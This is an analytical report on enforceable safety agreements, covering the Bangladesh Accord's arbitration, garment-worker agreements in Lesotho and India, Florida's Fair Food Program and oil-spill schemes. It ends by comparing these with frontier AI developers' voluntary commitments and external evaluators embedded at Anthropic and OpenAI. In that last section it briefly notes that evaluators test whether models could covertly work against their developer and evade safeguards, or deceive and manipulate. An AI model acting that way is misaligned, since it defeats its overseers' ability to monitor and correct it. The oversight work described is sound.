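A union that went to arbitration under the 2023 agreement would still have to argue over whether a missed deadline is itself a breach, which was the hardest question in 2016. The agreement obliges a brand to "require the factory to implement these corrective actions" on a mandatory schedule, in almost the same words as before. It also keeps the duty to negotiate terms that make repairs "financially feasible", but does not define the phrase.

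The new text does make some facts easier to establish. If a supplier reports that it cannot afford a repair, the Secretariat must be told, and the Secretariat refers unmet requests for finance to the committee. An arbitrator could then see when the supplier asked for help and what the brand did, instead of reconstructing the supplier's finances years later. The text also makes brands responsible for ensuring that their agents and other middlemen support the programme.

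Other changes favour the brands. The safety officer can extend a deadline when something outside the factory's control causes a delay, provided the factory is making reasonable progress. In the first cases, the parties had argued over whether brands owed anything for factories they no longer used. A brand's responsibility for a factory now normally ends once it has bought nothing there for 18 months and has given notice. This lets brands work out when their duties end, but it also gives them a way to leave a factory to avoid paying for safety work such as a sprinkler system.

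### Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government

Factory owners had not signed any of these agreements, but they had enough influence in Bangladesh to endanger the inspections on which the brands' duties depended. One owner took the Accord to the High Court after it cut off the owner's factory. The Accord then had to stop work in the country by the end of November 2018 unless the government granted an extension (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Bangladesh Accord on Fire & Building safety to cease operations in country*, 2018). Seating arbitration in The Hague did not protect the inspections, because Dutch courts supervise arbitrations and cannot decide who may inspect a building in Dhaka.

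The Accord appealed, and the dispute ended in a compromise. In May 2019 the Steering Committee signed a memorandum with the garment manufacturers' association to create a national body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, according to UNI Global Union's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*. The council took over inspections, training and workers' complaints in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners govern it together, so unions hold a third of the seats, down from half on the Steering Committee.

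The council had no binding way to hold brands to their promises. In May 2021, with the 2018 agreement about to expire, IndustriALL and UNI gave notice that they would leave the council. The unions and brands then agreed on a three-month extension, and in August they concluded the 2021 agreement. The threat probably helped, since brands would have had difficulty publicly defending a safety council without unions.

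The unions kept their contract with the brands but lost some control over the inspections that a claim would rely on. An arbitrator could still decide whether a brand had acted on an inspection report. But the report would now come from a council in which factory owners have a third of the seats, and the arbitrator could not order the council to inspect anything. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023) describes the council as independent and committed to the Accord's principles. The Steering Committee can withdraw its support if the council fails in its duties, but that would be a drastic response to a few weak inspections.

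### More signatories, and a renewal in 2026

Only 77 brands had joined when the 2021 agreement took effect, according to Fibre2Fashion's *77 brands commit to garment workers safety with International Accord* (2021). The number had grown to 199 by October 2023, and on 9 September 2026 the International Accord announced that it had reached 300, the most for any version of the agreement. These companies are based in 26 countries and buy from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employ over 3.4 million workers.

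Compulsory arbitration has evidently not deterred most brands, but there is little sign that anyone has used it recently. When Hoffman spoke in June 2024, the only Accord arbitrations mentioned were the two from 2016, and Hoffman said the new rules would make arbitration a reality in future. No later case seems to have become public. Brands may be complying, or the Secretariat may be settling disputes early, as the 2023 text intends. Unions may also still find claims too expensive, in which case companies are accepting a risk they consider remote.

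The programme expanded to Pakistan in January 2023. More than 250 workers had died there in a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi in 2012. The Pakistan Accord is a separate agreement under the International Accord, but its disputes go through the same committee and arbitration procedure. Brands and unions renewed it unchanged from 1 January 2026. The International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements* reports that more than 100 companies had signed again.

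Four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, indicated that they would not sign the Pakistan Accord. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* calls this "completely unacceptable", but the unions cannot take a company to arbitration for declining to join. Members of the International Accord need to sign up for only one country, so a brand can accept arbitration over its Bangladeshi suppliers but not its Pakistani ones.

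Both the Pakistan Accord and the 2023 International Accord run until 31 December 2026 and then renew automatically for three years. Under the international agreement, "either party" could prevent renewal by giving "the other" written notice at least 90 days before the term ended, which meant by 2 October. Neither the brands nor the unions seem to have announced that they gave notice, and three weeks before the deadline the Accord still described the renewal as automatic. If nobody gave notice, the arbitration clause will remain in force until the end of 2029.

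The wording suits a contract between two parties better than one between two union federations and 300 companies. It does not make clear whether a single brand's notice would end the agreement for everyone, for that brand alone or for nobody. If a brand gave notice and the unions disputed its effect, an arbitrator in The Hague might have to decide.

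## Enforceable safety agreements in Lesotho, India, Florida and oil shipping

Labour groups have used contracts like the Accord against dangers other than unsafe buildings. Jerrentrup (2024), in *Enforceable brand agreements the solution to the problem*, calls these contracts enforceable brand agreements and notes that few exist. Companies promise workers' representatives that they will use their purchase orders to change how a supplier behaves, and an independent party judges whether the supplier has complied. Garment workers in Lesotho and India have had such agreements on sexual harassment and violence, and farmworkers in Florida have one on their treatment in the fields. Two older contracts, on oil spills, are also relevant because the shipowners that signed them accepted liability for accidents in their own operations, whereas clothing brands had mostly promised to influence factories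 they did not own.

### Jeans factories in Lesotho

The Taiwanese manufacturer Nien Hsing employed about 10,000 workers at five factories in Lesotho, making jeans for Levi Strauss, The Children's Place and Kontoor Brands, the owner of Wrangler and Lee. The Worker Rights Consortium investigated conditions there and interviewed women in depth. Nearly two thirds of them had suffered sexual harassment or abuse, or had known at the time of a colleague who was suffering it, according to Abimourched, Matlho and colleagues in *Lesotho garment workers struck landmark deals to tackle gender-based violence*. The brands had not detected the problem through their codes of conduct and audits. Managers had pressed workers not to tell visiting auditors the truth.

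In August 2019 the three brands, Nien Hsing and five Lesotho trade unions and women's groups signed a set of linked contracts. Nien Hsing's signature is an important difference from the Accord, which no factory owner signed. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Agreement on the Prevention and Elimination of Gender-Based Violence and Harassment* (2019) sets out Nien Hsing's duties, which extend well into how the factories are run.

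A worker can complain to an independent office, whose investigators try to interview witnesses away from the factory before approaching the accused. An official called the Assessor, who must never have worked for Nien Hsing or the brands, then decides the case on the balance of the evidence. If there is already a plausible case, the Assessor can require the accused to disprove it. The Assessor can order penalties up to permanent dismissal from all five factories, and Nien Hsing has 14 days to carry them out or commit in writing to doing so. Nien Hsing can appeal only on behalf of a few top managers, and only on the ground that the finding was clearly wrong.

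The rules also aim to stop managers from covertly punishing workers who complain. Nien Hsing may not use fixed-term contracts except for temporary work, because a worker waiting for renewal is easy to threaten. If the Assessor upholds a complaint from someone on probation, the company has to keep that person on. Before dismissing anyone whose complaint succeeded, the company has to give the Assessor seven days' notice and its reasons, and the Assessor can block the dismissal.

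Each brand committed to reduce its orders if Nien Hsing violates the agreement, until the company complies again, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Leading apparel brands, trade unions, and women’s rights organizations sign binding agreements* (2019). The Maquila Solidarity Network adds that the cut must be large enough to give Nien Hsing a reason to comply, and that disagreements go to binding arbitration. The seat of arbitration is in the United States, according to Dunning and Tompkins's *Private Enforcement of Public Good*.

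The arbitration clause is in the brands' contracts. Nien Hsing's factory agreement has no such clause and makes the Assessor's report to an Oversight Committee the only means of enforcement. It bars lawsuits, except that the unions and women's groups may ask the federal courts in Washington to enforce an arbitration award made under a brand's contract.

This arrangement is better designed than the Accord's. A union arbitrating under the Accord had to prove that a brand had not done enough to "require" a repair, which meant going through years of letters. In Lesotho the Assessor settles what happened in the factory. The arbitrator would only have to decide whether a brand cut its orders after Nien Hsing broke the agreement, and purchase records would answer most of that question. The brand and the union could still disagree about whether the cut was large enough. A brand could claim that reducing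 its orders by five per cent was a sufficient warning to Nien Hsing, and the union could reply that the cut was too small to notice.

The agreement is also slightly inconsistent about who declares a breach. The main text gives the decision to the Assessor, but an appendix refers to a "determination by the Oversight Committee" that Nien Hsing is in violation. Brands and local organisations have equal votes on that committee. If a brand argued that its duty began only with the committee's decision, the unions could face a tied vote, as they did under the Accord in 2016.

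The programme's published results begin in February 2021, eighteen months after the signing, although the agreement had called for investigations within 60 days. The pandemic explains some of the delay. According to the Worker Rights Consortium, the investigating body completed 44 investigations of gender-based violence and harassment over the next 22 months. It found violations in 28 and ordered disciplinary action in all 28, including dismissals. LSE's *Holding the powerful to account*, an exhibition summary of Jerrentrup's research, lists 81 completed investigations and 404 calls for 2021 and 2022. The higher figure for investigations probably includes complaints about other matters. Both sources report that 6,159 people attended the training workshops.

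Twenty-eight proven violations are strong evidence that the complaints system worked better than the audits, which had found none. They don't show how much harassment remained, because complaints rise both when abuse increases and when workers start to trust the office. No arbitration against any of the three brands seems to have become public.

### Garment workers in Dindigul

In January 2021 a supervisor at the Natchi Apparel factory in Tamil Nadu, India, murdered Jeyasre Kathiravel, a 20-year-old worker and union member. Kathiravel was Dalit, from the group at the bottom of the Hindu caste system. The Worker Rights Consortium's *The Dindigul Agreement to Eliminate Gender-Based Violence and Harassment* describes harassment throughout the factory and the violent deaths of two other women workers, which appeared to be linked to their jobs.

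The factory's owner, Eastman Exports, signed an agreement in April 2022 with the Tamil Nadu Textile and Common Labour Union (TTCU), a union led by women and Dalit workers. H&M signed a linked contract with the union and two allied labour organisations, and Gap and PVH signed similar ones later that year. Nine years earlier, Gap had refused to join the Accord unless the parties removed binding arbitration, but it now accepted binding arbitration for a garment factory and a spinning mill with about 5,000 workers in total. Gap may have changed its mind about arbitration, or it may just have been more willing to accept a smaller risk.

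*The Dindigul Agreement to End Gender-Based Violence and Harassment*, a fact sheet by GLJ-ILRF, one of the labour organisations that signed the agreement, describes how it works. The union trains all workers and managers during paid hours. It also chooses shop floor monitors, who help colleagues report abuse and meet management regularly to resolve it. If a manager takes action against a monitor, this is presumed to be retaliation unless the manager can show otherwise.

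Indian law already required a committee at each workplace to hear harassment complaints. At these two sites, the union selects workers to fill most of the committee's seats, and Eastman must carry out the remedies the committee recommends. If Eastman fails to, independent assessors can investigate and report to an Oversight Committee, and the brands must then impose "business consequences" on Eastman until it complies. In Jerrentrup's example, if a supplier refused workers paid time off for training, H&M would have to respond through its orders.

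A brand that fails to respond can face binding arbitration in Stockholm. GLJ-ILRF calls Stockholm the brands' home jurisdiction, which is true of H&M but not of Gap or PVH. The clause draws on Clean Clothes Campaign's *Model Arbitration Clauses for the Resolution of Disputes Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (2020), which four labour organisations wrote after studying disputes under the Accord and other agreements. The clause also lets organisations that signed only as witnesses bring a case, which the Accord did not.

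The Oversight Committee has three labour members, one from Eastman, up to two from the brands, and an independent expert. If the expert has a vote, it would be the deciding one when the two sides disagreed. This would remove the cause of the 2017 argument over admissibility.

Workers raised 185 grievances through the complaints system between April and December 2022, of which 98 per cent were resolved, including all 23 about gender-based violence and harassment, according to Global Labor Justice's *In the first year, 98% of grievances were resolved*. A second review, by Cornell University's Global Labor Institute, counted more than 200 grievances, according to Global Labor Justice's *Investor Guidance on Dindigul Agreement* (2025). If that is a running total, complaints nearly stopped after the first nine months, but if it covers only the second year, they continued at about the same rate.

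The Cornell researchers found that all grievances about gender-based violence had been resolved, 73 per cent of them in the fortnightly meetings between the union and management. Once workers had a safe way to report harassment, they also used it to raise other complaints, mostly about health and safety problems such as poor ventilation.

Global Labor Justice also reports a 16 per cent rise in garments finished per worker, 15 per cent fewer rejected garments, and a fall in worker turnover of 65 or 67 per cent (the document gives both figures). These figures come from a party to the agreement, in a document written to persuade investors, and there is no comparison factory. Eastman also gained something easier to verify when US customs officials lifted an import ban on the supplier after finding that the agreement had dealt with the signs of forced labour there.

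Cornell's assessment, as summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* (2025), concludes that the agreement succeeded but might not work elsewhere. The women already trusted the union when it entered the factories, because it had spent years in the villages where many of them lived, helping them with domestic violence and other problems. A union without that history could gain access to a factory through a contract but would still have to earn the workers' trust.

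As in Lesotho, nobody seems to have publicly taken a brand to arbitration. Workers' complaints were being resolved inside the factory, so the clause may have worked as a threat. But a union whose members' jobs depend on three foreign customers also has an obvious reason not to sue one of them.

### When the orders stop

Both agreements punish the supplier by reducing its orders, which only works while brands are still buying from it. According to LSE's summary, brands in both cases stopped buying from the factories after signing, which led to large job losses.

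The number of workers at Dindigul fell by 34 per cent as orders declined, according to Ecotextile News' *Agreement curbs GBVH but will brands return*. If the workforce started at 5,000, the drop was about 1,700 jobs. In Lesotho, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lesotho* records reports from September 2023 that Nien Hsing had closed several subsidiaries, including one of the five factories named in the agreement, for lack of international demand.

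It is hard to tell how much the agreements contributed to this. Brands may avoid a factory because of a murder or an abuse scandal even if no one signs a contract afterwards, and demand for jeans can fall for unrelated reasons. New American tariffs then hit Lesotho's whole garment industry in 2025. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Levi's told a reporter that year that its plans were unchanged, and Nien Hsing said it had orders until early 2026. So at least one of the three brands had not left after signing.

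The design has this weakness whatever the reason a brand stops ordering, though. When a brand leaves for commercial reasons, a supplier that kept the agreement loses the same business it would have lost for breaking it, and its workers are hurt as they would be by the sanction. The union also can't threaten the supplier with the loss of a customer that has already left.

Jerrentrup concludes that such agreements need binding commitments to keep buying. The Accord's two-year promise on order volumes was a weak version of this. A stricter promise would be harder to obtain because few companies will guarantee purchases from a factory without knowing whether the clothes will sell. A duty to keep buying would also have to lapse when the supplier broke the rules, or it would protect the party at fault.

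### Tomato farms in Florida

During the Lesotho negotiations, representatives of the unions and women's groups met the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, and took ideas for the design from its Fair Food Program.

In that programme the coalition has contracts with large buyers of tomatoes, such as restaurant and supermarket chains. The buyers pay a small premium on each pound, which pickers receive in their wages, and agree to buy only from growers in good standing. Growers follow a code of conduct that covers forced labour, sexual harassment and working conditions. A separate monitoring body, the Fair Food Standards Council, audits the farms and investigates workers' complaints. If it suspends a grower, the buyers must stop buying from that grower.

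In Florida, the buyer's central duty is to stop buying from suspended farms, and a breach is easy to prove. If the council suspends a farm on 1 February and a supermarket accepts a lorryload of its tomatoes on 10 February, the delivery note proves the breach. An arbitrator would not need to decide whether the supermarket had used enough influence, as under the Accord, or cut its orders by enough, as in Lesotho. Specialist farm investigators would already have made the difficult judgements about what happened in the field.

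The sanction also suits the product better. A grower with a ripe crop has only days to sell it, so losing several large customers at once is an immediate threat. And a supermarket has fewer places to buy fresh tomatoes in winter than a clothing brand has to buy jeans, although it can buy them from Mexico.

Jerrentrup names the programme as a prominent enforceable brand agreement, a type of contract she describes as enforced through binding arbitration. But no arbitration against a buyer seems to have become public, and the programme's reputation rests on suspensions and on complaints that never reached a lawyer. Abimourched and colleagues, who helped to make the Lesotho agreements that borrowed from the programme, call it "remarkably successful" in ending sexual harassment and coercion in Florida's fields. Their opinion is informed but sympathetic, and they give no figures to support it.

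### Tanker owners and oil companies

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off the Scilly Isles, near the south-western tip of Britain, and spilled 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. It was the worst maritime pollution incident up to that time. Millions of people watched on television as British aircraft bombed the wreck to try to burn off the oil.

Governments began to negotiate treaties on who should pay for such spills. At the same time, the industry created two voluntary schemes, probably because tanker owners preferred to set their own rules. These were TOVALOP (the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution) and CRISTAL (the Contract Regarding an Interim Supplement to Tanker Liability for Oil Pollution).

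Under TOVALOP, a tanker owner promised to compensate national governments for cleaning up oil from its ship, and to compensate anyone who took measures against an immediate threat from a spill. This liability became strict, meaning that the owner paid, up to a limit, even if it had not been careless. CRISTAL, which the oil companies funded, paid for damage above that limit, up to a limit of its own.

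As a hypothetical example, suppose the owner's limit for a ship was $5 million and a government spent $8 million clearing its beaches. The owner would pay the first $5 million and the CRISTAL fund would pay the other $3 million. If the cost exceeded both limits, the government would bear the rest under these schemes. The limits gave the companies a known maximum loss, which Gap's chief executive said the Accord lacked, and made the risk insurable.

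Insurance made the promise credible. Owners took part through their protection and indemnity clubs, the mutual insurers that cover most shipping liabilities, and every participant had to be insured for what it might owe. A new organisation, the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, checked that owners could pay. The oil companies owed their CRISTAL obligations to a Bermuda company, which held the money. Tanker hire contracts also came to include a clause in which the owner guaranteed that it belonged to TOVALOP, which presumably made it harder for other owners to hire out their tankers.

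TOVALOP covered half of the world's tanker tonnage when it came into force in 1969, and 99 per cent by 1972. Neither the Accord nor any of its successors has come near that share of its industry. But the figure measures only membership, and a scheme that includes nearly every company can still pay claims slowly or pay too little. Dunning's account does not discuss disputed claims.

Dunning sees the schemes as less sophisticated than the Accord in two ways. First, they had no equivalent of the unions. Members contracted with one another, for the benefit of governments and others who had not signed. Second, the schemes did little to prevent spills, since nobody inspected the tankers and ordered repairs. Owners had a financial reason to avoid accidents, but the contract left them to decide how.

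Perhaps the schemes could work without a union because oil spills are hard to hide. People outside a factory may never learn of a harassed worker or a locked fire exit, but they can see oil on a public beach. The main victim of a spill is also a government, which has lawyers, money and the power to pass laws against the industry. An owner that refused to pay would also have strengthened the case for the treaties the industry hoped to hold off.

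Amended versions of the two conventions on oil pollution gradually replaced TOVALOP and CRISTAL, which closed in February 1997 after almost thirty years. Dunning regards both schemes as transitional, and says the same of the Accord.

### Dunning's conditions

Dunning used the oil schemes to test whether other industries could copy the Accord. He thinks the Accord cases proved that arbitrators can decide disputes of public interest when the duties are precise. Whether companies will sign such a contract, and whether it will then work, depends on circumstances. Dunning lists those that helped the Accord:

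- A sudden disaster killed many people in public view.
- The companies came under heavy pressure. Reporters found Western labels in the rubble, and an online petition drew 900,000 signatures in less than a month.
- The companies rightly expected the pressure to last.
- Many competitors signed together, a few of them very large, so that none was at a disadvantage.
- The other side was concentrated and fairly well funded. The union federations could negotiate the contract, help run it and take companies to arbitration.
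- The danger was concentrated in one fairly small country.

His 2022 article with Tompkins proposes a similar agreement on climate change for oil and gas companies. It adds that companies may also sign to reduce the risk of regulation or lawsuits.

The four cases fit this list unevenly.

| Condition | Lesotho | Dindigul | Florida | Oil spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden public disaster | No, an investigation | A murder | No, a long campaign | The Torrey Canyon |
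| Competitors bound together | Three brands | Three brands | Many large buyers | Nearly all tanker owners |
| Organised opponent able to enforce | Local unions and women's groups, with American help | A local union with foreign allies | A farmworkers' coalition | None in the contract |
| Problem in one place | Five factories | Two sites | Mostly one state at first | Worldwide |

Companies have signed enforceable agreements without a disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza. The brands in Lesotho signed after a report by investigators, and the Florida buyers after years of campaigning. These cases weaken Dunning's explanation for why forestry has nothing like the Accord. Forestry also has active campaign groups, but he doubts that a single shocking event could occur there. He cites a 2017 count in which 447 of 718 companies with forest products in their supply chains had made 760 promises about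 deforestation, a fifth of them dormant. The Lesotho case suggests that a well-documented investigation and a few exposed companies can be enough, at least for a small agreement.

The oil schemes covered every ocean, so geography matters less than it appears to. Almost every tanker owner did business through a small number of insurers and oil companies, and anyone who could persuade those few companies could reach the owners.

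Dunning's list of conditions may understate the importance of a level playing field, which he treats mainly as a reason to sign. In Lesotho and Dindigul, three brands signed without one, and problems came later. The Worker Rights Consortium names H&M, Authentic Brands, Walmart and Marks & Spencer as recent customers of the Dindigul factory. Only H&M signed, so the others could buy elsewhere without breaking any promise. Tanker owners had no comparable alternative once 99 per cent of the world's tonnage was in TOVALOP.

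The Florida and oil contracts easily meet the requirement for precise wording. The Lesotho and Dindigul agreements prohibit conduct that no drafter could list completely, so they let an independent person decide each complaint and make the brand's duty depend on whether the supplier complies with the decision. A broad standard therefore need not rule out arbitration, provided that the contract says whose judgement counts and what the company must do next. Neither the Lesotho nor the Dindigul agreement is precise about what the company must do.

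Companies signed all four of these agreements, so the cases can show that a condition is unnecessary but not that any set of conditions is sufficient. Dunning and Tompkins's climate proposal is more useful for testing sufficiency. They observed in 2022 that the top 100 companies accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of global oil and gas activity, that several large producers had announced net-zero goals, and that the industry routinely used arbitration. These conditions look at least as promising as those in the garment trade in 2012, but no oil company seems to have signed such an agreement since. The financial alliance described at the start of their article had more than 450 members and no blanket requirement to stop financing coal.

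## What frontier AI developers have promised and who now judges it

Sixteen AI companies also made joint safety promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) describes the commitments as voluntary, and the companies do not owe them to anyone in particular. The British and South Korean governments announced them without becoming parties, and no union or campaign group signed. If a company broke a commitment, an arbitrator would struggle to identify anyone entitled to bring a claim.

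The strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. A company whose new model is about to cross a threshold can therefore change the threshold and publish its reasons.

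The commitments state that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but not who should assess this. Companies must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help judge whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

The only deadline in the commitments required the companies to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. They add that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of it a legal requirement.

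### Frameworks that their authors can rewrite

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its own policy on the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with that policy and describes how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Various OpenAI officers can propose changes to the governance framework, and the legal department runs the process. Important changes go "for oversight" to the board of OpenAI's Irish company and to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI has to publish the change and its reasons "within 30 days of the update", so the public may not learn that a promise has been weakened until a month later. Under the Accord, a brand would have needed the unions' agreement before making such a change.

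OpenAI used to promise that it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it rewrote its Preparedness Framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. One argument for the change is that withholding a model protects fewer people once its dangerous abilities are available elsewhere. Several safety experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update, but people who had relied on the old promise had no say in the new one. The Accord had no such exception, so a brand could not excuse an unrepaired factory on the grounds that its competitors bought there too.

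Anthropic and Google DeepMind also control the wording of their own frameworks. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help choose its directors. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The review would cover whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, left Google's own governance bodies to decide whether safeguards were adequate, and said the approach might change. None of these frameworks lets an outsider bring a dispute before a neutral decision-maker.

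At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group first advises the company's leadership on whether a model is safe enough. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can then delay a release until it is satisfied, according to a progress report by OpenAI (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had delayed releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring.

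That is a stronger internal check than most clothing brands had in 2013, but it is still internal. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise, and Kolter is one of the two who do not.

Public authorities can also judge some of these promises, so the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. The European Commission enforces the European rules, and California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own framework and seek up to $1 million per violation. But no one else can bring such a case under the California law, and the developer can amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

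### Deadlines and judgements

If a developer copied its current promises word for word into a contract with an outside group, an arbitrator could easily decide whether it had kept some of them.

| Promise | Made in | What an arbitrator would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the French summit | Seoul commitments | Whether the document existed on the date |
| Publish important changes "within 30 days" | OpenAI's governance framework | The dates of the change and the notice |
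| Assess the framework "at least once every 12 months" | OpenAI's governance framework | Whether OpenAI did an assessment in time |
| Recognise the top cyber tier when a model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided | OpenAI's governance framework | What the model can do, and how many systems are "many" |
| Reduce risks to "acceptable levels" before release | OpenAI's governance framework | What level of risk is acceptable, and to whom |

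The promises that are easiest to check tend to matter least. For example, OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. An arbitrator could quickly verify that it had made each decision, but OpenAI could keep the promise without ever updating the report.

The capability tiers are more useful. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to make a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Experts could test this by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the older tools. They might disagree about what counts as "meaningful", but they would have experimental results to judge from. OpenAI has not yet settled on any tiers for harmful manipulation, such as covert influence on elections, so experts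 would have no threshold to test a model against.

Even where tiers exist, OpenAI does not treat test results as conclusive. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is reasonable, since a test can miss an ability that users later discover, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. But an arbitrator could hardly find that OpenAI had broken a promise to use its own judgement unless OpenAI had acted in bad faith or used no judgement at all.

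The arbitrator could more easily judge whether a developer had kept its promises about documentation. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable events would undermine that conclusion. If OpenAI released a model on 1 March and wrote the justification on 10 March, it would be in breach regardless of the model's capabilities. An honest justification that turned out to be wrong would be much harder to challenge.

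Under the Accord, an independent Safety Inspector made such technical judgements. OpenAI's governance framework has no comparable role. The company "may solicit" outside experts' views but is free to disregard them.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its rivals did.

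The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had started work. Anthropic gives the team's six members company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over them.

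This improves on METR's earlier work with several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies supplied internal models and confidential information, and METR could disclose only the non-public facts that they approved. An evaluator working under those terms can reach a conclusion the companies dislike but may be unable to explain it. The freedom to publish has practical value because METR has since disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI is accelerating the company's research.

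Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR should be able to meet the second condition. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could work without a fee from any developer.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. More importantly for adjudication, Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

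Gyges's last objection still applies to the terms Anthropic announced a month later. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors because their powers come from the law, while METR's depend on Anthropic's consent. Expelling METR would be very embarrassing for Anthropic, which provides some protection. Gap's version of the Accord, in which expulsion was the only penalty, would have offered roughly that protection and nothing more.

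### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
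- METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

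Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it is more like a factory hiring an engineer than a factory being inspected.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but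 does not pay Transluce or its staff.

Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information". Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. A company can use such a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, so the public report could not show whether OpenAI had kept a promise about how it uses such models. The Safety and Security Committee receives the full report.

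Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo might be able to establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers of the report can only guess at the reason for a refusal, whereas an arbitrator could treat it as evidence against OpenAI.

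Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits on its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. The right discourages secrecy, because a report full of acknowledged gaps would look bad for OpenAI, but it cannot supply the missing information.

OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors also include a period for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that OpenAI broke a promise, because the company can't undo the breach.

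OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, sets out a procedure for disagreements under the heading "Oversight and dispute resolution". If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the matter goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The procedure resembles the first stage of a complaint under the Accord, except that the committee has no members from Transluce's side and there is no appeal to an arbitrator.

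In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they did not meet Altman's pledge, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI can reply that these are pilots and that it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. An arbitrator could compare what employees and the assessors can see and decide whether Altman has broken the pledge, but he made it to the public at large, so nobody can bring the case.

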